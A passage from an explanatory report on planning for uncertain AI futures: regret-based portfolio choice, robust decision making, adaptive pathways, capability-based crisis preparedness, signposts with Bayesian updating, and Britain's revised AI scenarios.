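| Defensive | 8 | 4.25 |

The optimists would concentrate and the sceptics would invest defensively. The diversified portfolio is a compromise, second-best for both. It is also not a secure choice, because its lead under minimax regret is small and depends on a guessed return. If it returned 39 per cent in Boom instead of 45, its largest regret would be 51, and the fund would choose the concentrated portfolio.

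### How a bad option can change the answer

Suppose someone offers the fund a gamble that returns 120 per cent in Boom and loses 80 per cent in every other cell. Its worst case is worse than any other portfolio's. Its expected return is 20 per cent on the optimists' weights and −70 per cent on the sceptics', so neither camp would choose it. Its largest regret is 110, so minimax regret rules it out too. But it raises the best return available in Boom from 90 to 120 per cent, which adds 30 points to every other portfolio's regret in that cell.

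| Portfolio | Largest regret without the gamble | Largest regret with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in AI | 50 | 50 |
| Diversified | 45 | 75 |
| Defensive | 80 | 110 |
| Gamble | – | 110 |

The fund now chooses the concentrated portfolio, although nothing about AI or the three original portfolios has changed. The max-min rule and maximizing expected returns don't have this flaw, because under either one, adding an option that the fund rejects doesn't change its choice.

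A manager who wanted to concentrate the fund's investments could therefore get that result by adding an extreme option to the list. To prevent this, the fund should agree on the list before anyone calculates regrets, and leave out anything it would never be allowed to buy. It should then repeat the calculation with each option removed in turn, and tell its trustees if the choice changes.

The fund can also set a limit that does not depend on which other portfolios are on the list. If it needs at least 75 per cent of its money to pay pensions, the concentrated portfolio fails in Glut and Bust. The diversified and defensive portfolios pass in all four cells, so they are robust actions by this standard. The fund can then use probabilities or regret to choose between them.

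### Robust decision making

A plan that survives four scenarios may fail in a fifth that nobody wrote down. Robust decision making, a method from RAND, tests a plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. It uses computing power to improve decisions, not predictions, as Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explains. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backwards. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it would fail. The work has four steps:

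1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
2. Analysts run a computer model many times with different assumptions and record how the plan performs.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate failure from success.
4. They compare ways of repairing the plan, including what each would cost, and test the new version in the same way.

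The regional government could do a small version by hand. Suppose the data-centre developer needs to earn 60 a year to repay the region's loan, and earns 100 when the site is full and rents are at their 2027 level. Its income in nine possible cases is:

| | Rents unchanged | Rents fall by a quarter | Rents halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site full | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Site 80 per cent full | 80 | 60 | 40 |
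| Site 60 per cent full | 60 | 45 | 30 |

The developer can't repay in four of the nine cases. If the region spread the repayments over more years, so that the developer needed only 45 a year, the developer would fail to repay in two. In both, rents halve while at least a fifth of the site stands empty. The region's advisers then only have to judge whether those two things are likely enough to happen together to justify refusing the loan, even if they disagree about when AGI will arrive. The region must also weigh the fact that spreading the repayments keeps its money at risk for longer.

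RAND used the full method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as failing when its costs, including the cost of water shortages, were at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. The analysts varied six factors, but high costs came from a combination of three: less rain, less of the rain reaching the aquifers, and climate change affecting imported water more than the agency expected.

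The agency then considered checking the gap between supply and demand every five years and taking further action if it grew too wide. With the same initial investments, this cut the number of failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and water storage, which failed in 25 cases. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported this version. As with Chen's simulations of the demand spiral, the proportion of failures is not a probability.

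A second example shows how an unnoticed assumption can determine the result. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money because they assumed that Congress would pay uninsured property owners nothing after an attack. RAND varied this payment from nothing to all of the owners' losses, along with 16 other factors. The guarantee saved money under almost any other assumption about the payment, and Congress renewed it. This is RAND's account of its own method's success, but the lesson applies to AI. Anyone who estimates the cost of mass job losses should vary how much the government would spend on displaced workers, since leaving this out amounts to assuming it would spend nothing.

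The full method is harder to apply to AI because there is no agreed model of how capability affects jobs, profits or safety. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, describes how the researchers Hua and Belfield tried to test whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. Their five factors, which included the speed of progress and the number of leading developers, gave 486 combinations. This was too many to assess by hand, so they mostly examined one factor at a time. That approach can miss problems that appear only when two factors combine, as they did in the Californian case.

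Convergence Analysis also points out that a strategy is unlikely to work in every scenario. When it works in some and fails in others, planners have to ask which group is more likely. Robust decision making can narrow that question, as it did for the region's loan, but often cannot remove it.

### Adaptive pathways

The Californian agency's revised plan worked better largely because the agency could change it later. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to plan such changes in advance, using water management in the Rhine delta as an example. The method starts from the idea that every action has a "sell-by date", after which it no longer meets its objective. The conditions that make it fail are its tipping point. Those conditions arise at different times in different scenarios, and planners need only a rough estimate of when.

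The planners first set a minimum standard and list the possible actions. They estimate each action's sell-by date in each scenario and work out which actions could follow it. They draw the results like a metro map, where each line is an action, a terminal marks its tipping point, and transfer stations show where planners can switch to another action. A scorecard compares the costs and side effects of each route.

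In one simplified example, the existing policy fails after four years and four actions could replace it. Actions A and D would work for the full 100 years in every scenario. Action B would last only about five years. Action C would last 100 years in all but one scenario, in which planners would have to switch to another action. The choice depends partly on cost, since a cheap action that lasts five years may be worthwhile if a better one can follow it.

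An employment ministry could use this approach to plan for job losses from AI. Suppose its retraining scheme has room for 100,000 people a year, and AI displaces 40,000 people this year. The scheme will be full in about ten years if that number grows by 10 per cent a year, or in two if it grows by 60 per cent.

The ministry's next action is to set up an insurance scheme that would cover part of a displaced worker's lost wages. If setting it up takes three years, the ministry can wait more than six years to start in the slow scenario, but in the fast one it is already a year late. It could pass the law and build the payment system now, then decide later whether to pay benefits. This would waste some money if the job losses never came, but far less than paying benefits nobody needed.

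Haasnoot and colleagues also recommend actions that make the basic plan safer from the start. Hedging actions, such as a reserve fund for the insurance scheme, limit uncertain harm. Shaping actions make success more likely, and a tax break for firms that retrain their own staff might do this. The ministry would still need to decide which facts should trigger the next action.

Similar ideas appear in the literature on AI policy. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies monitor what AI can do, sort its uses by risk and apply controls that depend on conditions, instead of relying on fixed compliance rules. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls for regulators to have the resources to act early, expand their response and adapt it as conditions change. Both proposals describe how institutions should work,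 so a government would need to add its own tipping points and lead times to turn them into pathways, as in the ministry's example.

### The value of keeping options open

Flexibility is worth paying for when useful information will arrive before the final decision. The disagreement between the region's two advisers, described earlier, depends on whether customers will still be renting all of the 2027 chips in 2030, so waiting until then would give the region useful information. Suppose a bank offers to finance the developer until 2030 and, for a fee, gives the region the right to take over the loan at that point on the original terms.

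The loan is worth 10 if returns are good and costs 6 if they are poor. The optimist thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that customers will still rent all the chips, and a 75 per cent chance of good returns if they do. Before the fee, the right to decide later is worth:

0.70 × (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 6) = 4.2

The pessimist's figures are 30 and 60 per cent, which give 1.1.

| | Lend now | Never lend | Decide in 2030, before the fee |
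|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 3.6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Pessimist | −2.0 | 0 | 1.1 |

If the fee is 0.5, both advisers should prefer to pay and wait, although they disagreed about whether to lend in 2027. If the fee is 1, the optimist would rather lend at once. The bank might well charge more than 1, because it would be left with the loan whenever the region turned it down.

According to *Multiple-shot robust decision making (e.g. adaptation pathways)*, MEDIATION's guidance on adapting to climate change, the cost of waiting is usually fairly easy to calculate, but the value of the options it preserves is harder to estimate. Financial analysts value options with models that assume particular patterns of price movements. Nobody has a record for AI equivalent to that of market prices, so the region's result can be no more reliable than the advisers' probabilities.

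Haasnoot and colleagues trace the broader principle to Rosenhead and Collingridge. Rosenhead proposed judging a strategy's robustness by how many options it keeps open. Collingridge argued in 1980 that people who do not know what side effects a new technology will have should make decisions they can correct later. The principle favours a three-year contract with an AI supplier over a ten-year one, even at a somewhat higher price. It helps less with an irreversible step, such as publishing a model that anyone can download.

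### Planning for short timelines

Whether governments should prepare for AGI to arrive within a few years depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Sarma and colleagues argue that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and countries with better plans may pull ahead. They add that if it does not arrive until 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical experts, systems for testing AI and ways to follow its progress, all of which would still be useful.

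The opposing argument is that preparing too early also does harm. Money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present problems. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and may hold back AI tools used for defence. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread widely and nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted. The argument for preparing can also justify almost any expense if the imagined catastrophe is large enough.

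The probability threshold helps explain both positions. Hiring people to test AI systems costs little compared with a disaster, so the threshold is low. A licensing law that prevents useful products from being developed may cost much more, so its threshold may be much higher. The claim that preparing costs less than being unprepared may therefore hold for hiring testers but not for the licensing law.

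How well a precaution works matters just as much. Suppose one costs 1 and could avert a loss of 1,000. If it always worked, it would be worth taking when the chance of catastrophe was above 0.1 per cent, so even the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent estimate for extinction would justify it. If it worked only one time in a hundred, the chance would have to be above 10 per cent, and the median AI expert's 3 per cent estimate would not be enough. People who argue for expensive precautions therefore need evidence both that the danger is real and that the precautions work.

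Sarma and colleagues respond to the two arguments by dividing actions into two classes. Some are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of AI progress and forums for international coordination. For AI laboratories they include safety research, and for research funders, better forecasting and measurement. Other actions make sense only if transformative AI arrives at a particular time. Decision-makers who impose strict safety rules in the near term are assuming that it will arrive soon, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming that they will have time to respond. They should state these assumptions and review them.

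When to act also depends on the policy area. Security policy should respond to capabilities that AI has shown in tests, before they are widely available, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on the labour market are visible, but the systems that deliver it take years to prepare. Sarma and colleagues also want support for research, talent and computing infrastructure to continue whatever people believe about timelines.

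That last recommendation is the least convincing, because computing infrastructure would lose its value in Glut or Bust. Their analysis largely assumes that investment and progress will continue and does not develop a scenario of long stagnation. Technical expertise would probably still be useful in such a scenario, but a publicly financed data centre might not be. At the other extreme, they acknowledge that many of the preparations will not be ready if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some laboratory leaders expect.

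### Capability-based planning for AI crises

A list of useful actions is more credible if somebody has tested each one against many scenarios. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried this with a method that defence and homeland security planners already use. They asked what a government would need to be able to do in a wide range of crises, rather than ranking dangers by likelihood. They cite Britain's pandemic planning as a warning. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans were not designed for a disease like COVID-19 that people could spread without symptoms.

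They began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to match every combination. They wanted to keep one type of danger from dominating the set, as terrorism had in the United States, where it featured in 12 of 15 official planning scenarios. Eight combinations for each of four crises should give 32 scenarios, but the total appears as 28 in one place in the paper and 29 in another.

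They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action and a target, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, raters answered three yes-or-no questions about a capability: whether the crisis called for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

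A capability meets the no-regret rule in a scenario if the crisis calls for it, its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are no worse than 2. Its overall score is the proportion of scenarios in which it meets the rule. Mengesha and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with four others:

- a decisive-only rule, which requires the highest effectiveness score;
- a do-no-harm rule, which accepts only capabilities with the lowest side effects;
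- a load-bearing rule, which requires that nothing else could do the job;
- a worst-case rule, which applies the load-bearing test only to scenarios that threaten human existence.

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems ranked first with 32 per cent. Coordination was useful in many crises but rarely decided the outcome.

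Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this pattern holds, a government could begin preparing before it has agreed on how much risk to accept. They treat the ranking itself as tentative because they had rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Some of the agreement between the rules also comes from how they are designed, because any capability that satisfies the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario necessarily satisfies the no-regret rule there, and all five rules rely on the same effectiveness scores.

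"No-regret" is also an overstatement. The lowest score for side effects covers capabilities whose only drawbacks are financial and operational, so a very expensive capability could qualify. Every scenario in the set is a crisis, so the rule doesn't test whether a government would regret the spending if no crisis came. When the team compared its scenarios with the five British ones for 2030, every crisis could occur in at least two of the five, but only 14 per cent could occur in the one called Slow Burn, so a minister who expects slow progress could still regret much of the spending.

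Another result is that the response in some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities and would fail if any one of them were missing. This makes it risky to buy capabilities one at a time from the top of the ranking, because a government that bought the best six might be no safer in those scenarios than one that bought none. Nearly all of the 13 also had to be in place before the crisis, because governments usually could not improvise them in time.

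Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check in advance which contacts at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators would take part in a response. These recommendations cost little, which makes them the easiest to defend, even to a sceptic. Their method covers what a government should have ready but not when to invest in it. Adaptive pathways could help with the timing.

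### What ministries, firms and funds can do

People who accept the same forecast can reasonably prepare for different things if their aims, options and limits differ. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who weigh security against innovation differently. The table applies their two classes of action to four kinds of organisation.

| | Useful in most scenarios | Depends on how AI develops | Who pays for preparing too much | Who pays for preparing too little |
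|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Experts who can test AI; a named lead for each kind of crisis | Strict safety rules; large payments to displaced workers | Taxpayers and small firms | Displaced workers and the public |
| Firm that uses AI | Short contracts; staff who can work without AI | Replacing staff with AI | Shareholders | Customers, staff and shareholders |
| AI developer | Safety research and testing | Delaying a new model | Shareholders | Mostly the public |
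| Pension fund | A spread of investments; a limit on losses | A large holding in AI companies | Members and sponsoring employers | Members and sponsoring employers |

A fund can sell most of its shares within days, although it may get a poor price if everyone else is selling. It can do little to change how AI develops. A ministry can influence events through laws and spending, but it often needs years to act and has no shares to sell if it turns out to be wrong, so it has to start preparing earlier and on weaker evidence.

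AI developers can do more than anyone else to prevent some kinds of harm, but they don't bear most of the cost of that harm. Suppose a developer could spend 2 on a safeguard against an accident that would cost society 50, of which the developer would pay 5. The safeguard is worth buying for society if the chance of an accident is above 4 per cent, but for the developer only if it is above 40 per cent. A developer that put the chance at 30 per cent would expect to lose money by adding the safeguard, even though society would gain far more than the safeguard cost. A law that made the developer pay for the whole accident would lower its threshold to 4 per cent.

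Mengesha and colleagues argue that a company with duties to its shareholders cannot bear the cost of slowing down AI development alone, and note that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise in November to delay training and deployment for as long as safety required. Safety research is easier to sustain than a slowdown because it can be useful under several views of the danger. According to Convergence Analysis, Anthropic has planned for AI safety to be easy, moderately hard or nearly impossible. The company wants better ways to make systems safe and to measure how safe they are. If the problem proves nearly impossible, the methods for making systems safe will fail, and their failure would be important evidence that the problem cannot be solved.

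In a pension fund, the manager chooses the investments but the members bear the losses. A manager who invests defensively and misses a boom may lose clients to competitors, so the regret of 80 in the Boom cell matters to the manager. A member about to retire cares more about the loss of 50 per cent in Bust, because the fund would then have to double its remaining money to recover. The trustees should therefore decide whose regret to minimise before they instruct the manager.

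## Choosing signposts and revising the scenarios

The employment ministry in the earlier example can pass its wage-insurance law now and decide later whether to pay benefits, but it has to know what to watch for in the meantime. A signpost is an observable fact that is evidence for some scenarios and against others. Planners choose signposts in advance because people on every side can usually fit an event into what they already believed once it has happened.

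### What makes a signpost useful

A signpost has to appear early enough to act on. The ministry's retraining scheme has room for 100,000 people a year, AI displaces 40,000 people this year, and the insurance takes three years to set up. Suppose the ministry decides to start setting up the insurance when displacement passes 60,000 a year. If displacement grows by 10 per cent a year, it passes 60,000 in a little over four years and fills the retraining scheme more than five years after that, so the insurance is ready in time. If it grows by 60 per cent a year, it passes 60,000 within a year and fills the scheme about a year later, nearly two years before the insurance is ready.

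The ministry therefore needs an earlier sign, such as a fall in hiring, though earlier signs are often harder to interpret. The Government Office for Science reports that hiring has slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and for jobs exposed to AI, but that robust evidence linking the slowdown to AI is still limited.

A good signpost is also hard to game, and customers' payments are harder to fake than AI benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues describe several ways those scores can be inflated. On MMLU, researchers found that GPT-4 could correctly guess missing answer options 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the model it released.

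Finally, the sign should be much more likely in one scenario than in another. Dramatic growth in AI capital expenditure fails this test because it would occur both in the region's Boom scenario and in the overbuilding that leads to Glut. If the growth had a 90 per cent chance in Boom and an 80 per cent chance in Glut, seeing it would lead someone who had thought the two equally likely to raise the probability of Boom only to 53 per cent. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the most robust signals about AGI timelines, since it shows that the industry believes in rapid progress. It is much weaker evidence that the investment will be profitable.

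### How a shared sign can widen a disagreement

In the earlier example, one camp gave fast capability growth a 60 per cent chance and the other gave it 5 per cent. Suppose both accept that a certain sign has a probability of 0.8 if growth is fast and 0.2 if it is slow. The sign is four times as likely under fast growth, so each camp multiplies its odds by four when it appears:

First camp: (0.60/0.40) × 4 = 6, and 6/(1 + 6) = 86 per cent

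Second camp: (0.05/0.95) × 4 = 0.21, and 0.21/(1 + 0.21) = 17 per cent

| Signs seen | First camp | Second camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| One | 86% | 17% | 68 points |
| Two | 96% | 46% | 50 points |
| Three | 99% | 77% | 22 points |

The sign widens the gap between the two camps even though both respond to it correctly. Multiplying the odds moves a probability furthest when it is near 50 per cent, so the first camp moves 26 points and the second only 12. Further signs narrow the gap because the first camp's probability has little room left to move.

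The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. If the deadline passes without the sign, the camps' estimates fall to 27 and 1 per cent, and the gap between them shrinks to 26 points.

The table assumes that the three signs are independent once the speed of growth is known. Three coding benchmarks would not be independent in this way, so together they might change the camps' views barely more than one would.

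People's beliefs can move further apart even as they come to agree on what to do. The hospital group described earlier should buy its cyber defences if fast growth has more than a 10 per cent chance. The two camps initially put that chance at 60 and 5 per cent, so they disagree about the purchase. One sign of fast growth raises their estimates to 86 and 17 per cent, and both then support it.

### When people dispute what a sign indicates

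Evidence has this effect only on people who accept that it is relevant. A market strategist may agree that an AI system has passed a difficult test but think the result doesn't help predict profit. He considers a pass equally likely whether returns are good or poor, so no number of passes changes his odds on good returns. If the sceptical camp took the same view of all three signs in the table, it would stay at 5 per cent while the other camp rose to 99, and the gap would grow to 94 points.

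People's forecasts can diverge even when they agree about what a sign shows. The two investors in the earlier example both gave good returns a 44 per cent chance, although one expected fast growth to hurt profits and the other expected it to help. If both see the same sign of fast growth, the first lowers the chance of good returns to 41 per cent and the second raises it to 58 per cent. Three such signs remove most of their disagreement about capability but leave their estimates for good returns at 40 and 77 per cent.

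A planner can find these problems early by asking each camp how likely every sign would be in every scenario. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum post, recommends that people borrow each other's breakdown of a question and fill in their own probabilities, since correcting a flawed model is easier than inventing one. The region's advisers might agree on these figures for the end of 2029:

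| Sign | Boom | Glut | Steady Trade | Bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can complete month-long software projects | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The rent for a 2027 chip has fallen by more than half | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The software test separates fast growth from slow, and the chip rent separates good returns from poor. If the advisers start with 25 per cent on each cell, see both signs and treat them as independent within each cell, they end up with 64 per cent on Glut, 16 per cent each on Boom and Bust, and 4 per cent on Steady Trade. With only one of the signs, Glut would have tied with either Boom or Bust.

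### The latest readings

Sarma and colleagues provide a table of observable indicators for the main points of dispute about AI. The indicators cover reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic effects, computing investment and abilities relevant to national security. This is a good starting list for planners, though none of them shows whether anyone makes a profit.

The table's description of the current state of AI, written in early 2026, is out of date. It places leading models well below experts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, had then declared that tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The table also lists AI's ability to carry out complex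 security operations by itself as limited. That was already doubtful, because Anthropic had reported in 2025 that AI automated 80 to 90 per cent of a Chinese cyber-espionage campaign.

A planner following both the laboratories and the investors could begin with five signposts:

| Subject | Signpost | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Length of software task that AI completes half the time | At least 16 hours (May 2026) |
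| Takeoff | Share of a laboratory's AI research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic (August 2026) |
| Diffusion | Share of firms using AI | About 25% in Britain (early 2026) |
| Returns | Yearly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI for each dollar of the four big cloud companies' capital expenditure | 18 cents (October revenue rate, planned 2026 spending) |
| Financing | Share of fund managers who expect a large cloud company to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months | 52% (November 2026) |

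The capability measure has reached its ceiling. METR recorded the 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The figure also depends on the required success rate, and at 80 per cent METR's reading that month was only 3.1 hours.

The trend is also easy to misjudge. According to the Government Office for Science, the task length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. The Office also quotes an older estimate that it doubles every seven months, which would have put it at only about 40 minutes by February 2026. Planners now need harder tests, preferably ones that outsiders run and keep private.

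The takeoff reading is Anthropic's claim about itself, published in September 2026 in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to the post, the share was below 1 per cent as recently as February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Sarma and colleagues consider this kind of measure the most relevant early sign of rapid gains, but note that laboratories may not want to share it for competitive reasons.

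Lee and Thompson list four things that would have to be true for AI to be close to improving itself without human help:

- AI writes high-quality code faster and better every few months.
- It moves from narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug, to open-ended ones, such as working out why a messy upgrade failed and repairing it.
- Engineers hand over more of their work with no loss of quality.
- AI outperforms the best human programmers, in the opinion of both the laboratories' own researchers and independent assessors.

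Better code is a weak signpost because it would also appear in a gradual takeoff. Agreement among outside evaluators is more valuable because they have less reason to exaggerate.

The British figure for diffusion has more than doubled since late 2023. In the United States, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). But a firm counts as a user even if only a few employees occasionally open a chatbot, and in British firms that use AI, fewer than a third of employees use it. In the Office's Augmented Growth scenario, about half of businesses adopt AI by 2030, but Britain could reach that share and still get little economic benefit.

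How much firms allow AI to do is a better sign. Britain's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools. It found that, among those used in finance, new ones increasingly let AI make transfers and trades, while earlier ones only let it read and analyse data. The observations ended in July 2025, so they need repeating.

The returns reading is rough, for the reasons given earlier, so whether it rises or falls is more informative than its level. If the laboratories' revenue doubled and spending stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 36 cents. The region would learn more from the rent and occupancy of data centres like the one it is financing.

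Financing can deteriorate before company accounts show poor returns, which makes it a useful early sign. But the survey figure measures fund managers' expectations, which can change with their mood. The interest rate that lenders charge data-centre developers would be a better signpost, because lenders lose money if they set it too low. A planner could also track how much of the spending the cloud companies fund with debt. The Government Office for Science argues that today's high valuations differ from those of the dot-com boom partly because companies have often funded investment from retained earnings. That argument would weaken if they came to rely on debt.

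### Automatic triggers and structured reassessment

After choosing a signpost, planners have to decide what to do when it appears. They can commit in advance to a particular response (an automatic trigger) or only to meeting and reconsidering (a structured reassessment).

Sarma and colleagues argue against automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams, saturated difficult benchmarks and gained users very quickly, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute a threshold's importance when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. They value indicators mainly for giving people a shared vocabulary and a regular way to assess events.

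They do recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, and suggest two: AI completing multiweek software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to review any plan that assumes AGI is far off. The software trigger illustrates their point about thresholds. In April 2026 Epoch AI published evidence that AI could already do some weeks-long coding tasks, so whether AI has crossed the threshold depends on how many tasks count as enough. Anthropic's 26 per cent is below the research threshold, but work that AI leads under supervision may not count as substantially automated.

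The history that Sarma and colleagues describe could also support automatic triggers. If governments did little as AI crossed one threshold after another, more meetings might also lead to little action. An organisation is also more likely to agree on a response before it knows which side the evidence will favour. The hospital group's two camps could agree today that the group will buy the defences if the sign appears, because both know they would want them then.

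Automatic triggers suit responses that are cheap or easy to reverse. If the sceptical camp puts the probability of fast growth at 17 per cent after seeing a sign, it should expect that sign to be a false alarm about five times in six. That is acceptable for defences that cost 2 and could prevent a loss of 20, but not for a law that would shut down useful products. A ministry could therefore release money for a payment system automatically when a signpost is reached, but require a review before paying any benefits.

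Reviews also have to be frequent enough to keep up with AI progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s. At the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would double between quarterly reviews and grow about 15-fold between annual ones.

### Turning scenarios into forecasting questions

Many of the events expected in a scenario would reveal little about whether it is coming true. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way of finding more informative ones. A conditional tree is a diagram that shows which events would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome, and by how much.

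The team interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events, usually at three dates before 2100, that would substantially change their estimate, and gave a new estimate for each event if it happened. Staff turned these events into 75 questions with precise conditions. For example, a broad concern about AI taking over administrative power became a question about 2030. It would resolve as "yes" if, among other possibilities, AI systems prevented at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

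Eight superforecasters estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the new questions with 10 popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the new ones were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. The best new question would still remove only 6.3 per cent of a forecaster's uncertainty, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best popular one. A question about revenue from deep learning came third, at 1.7 per cent, so commercial signposts may be useful even to people who care mainly about catastrophe.

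These results come from a handful of forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk. Nobody can yet check whether they will change their minds as they predicted, because the earliest questions resolve in 2030. Weak evidence also suggests that experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and alignment, while superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, so a single list may not serve both groups. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public. It also collects estimates of how likely extinction would be if the event in each question did or did not happen.

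The region can use the same method, with good returns by the end of 2032 as the final outcome. Its advisers have already identified one question, whether customers will still be renting all of the 2027 chips in 2030. By the earlier value-of-information formula, learning the answer would remove about 16 per cent of the optimist's uncertainty and 24 per cent of the pessimist's. These figures are invented, but questions about a loan should generally be more informative than questions about extinction, because the loan's outcome is only a few years away and neither adviser considers good returns nearly impossible.

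*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock 2021), first published in Foreign Affairs in 2020, proposes combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. Its method, as quoted in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, is to write clusters of questions that give "early, forecastable indications" of which future is emerging. A cluster for Glut could cover chip rents, empty data centres, the lag between open and private models, and cuts in capital expenditure. If forecasters raise their probabilities of the outcomes expected under Glut for most of these questions at once, Glut is becoming more likely, even if no single answer is decisive.

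Forecasts can also give a warning before the sign appears. The sceptical camp in the earlier calculation initially gives the sign a 23 per cent chance of appearing. If good forecasters persuade the camp that this chance is now 60 per cent, its estimate of the chance of fast growth should rise straight away from 5 to 11 per cent.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a paper by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman, turns this into a cycle. Planners break each scenario into drivers and signals, write forecasting questions about the signals, and keep the questions whose answers would be most informative. They then feed the forecasts back into the scenarios, and reconsider the scenarios when an answer contradicts an important assumption. The paper recommends timing this to fit the organisation's planning cycle, so that the results arrive in time to be used.

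### How Britain revised its scenarios

The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 but did not publish them until April 2025. Its second set followed in June 2026, with an annex comparing the two:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access rises from 1; adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1; the benefits of open models get more attention |
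| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1; global cooperation falls from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | None | Take-Off absorbs some of its themes |
| None | Augmented Growth | A new scenario, with capable AI, secure systems and stable employment |

The Office kept its original uncertainties but separated job displacement from adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. It had included no largely favourable future in 2023, and added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. The annex puts access in Slow Burn at 2, but the scenario itself puts it at 3.

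Events had overtaken several features of the 2023 set:

- AI Disappoints imagined that capabilities would improve only somewhat from the early 2020s, leaving investors looking for the next big development. By 2026 the Office thought AI was unlikely to disappoint conclusively, since companies could find new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed.
- AI Disrupts the Workforce relied on narrow systems, each built for particular tasks. In its successor, general AI can do most of what a remote worker does.
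- The 2023 report described leading models as having limited abilities in planning, reasoning, memory and mathematics. Its successor describes systems that reason through problems and work on long tasks with little supervision.
- In 2023 the Office named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the main developers. By 2026 it also listed xAI and three Chinese developers, and considered China the leader in open-weight models.

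The scores are harder to compare than they look, because the Office defines each scale relative to the AI of the time. Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 means the scenario now represents a slowdown, but its AI may well be more capable than the AI in the scenario it replaced. A fixed description, such as the length of project AI can complete, would let readers see how much each scenario's AI had changed.

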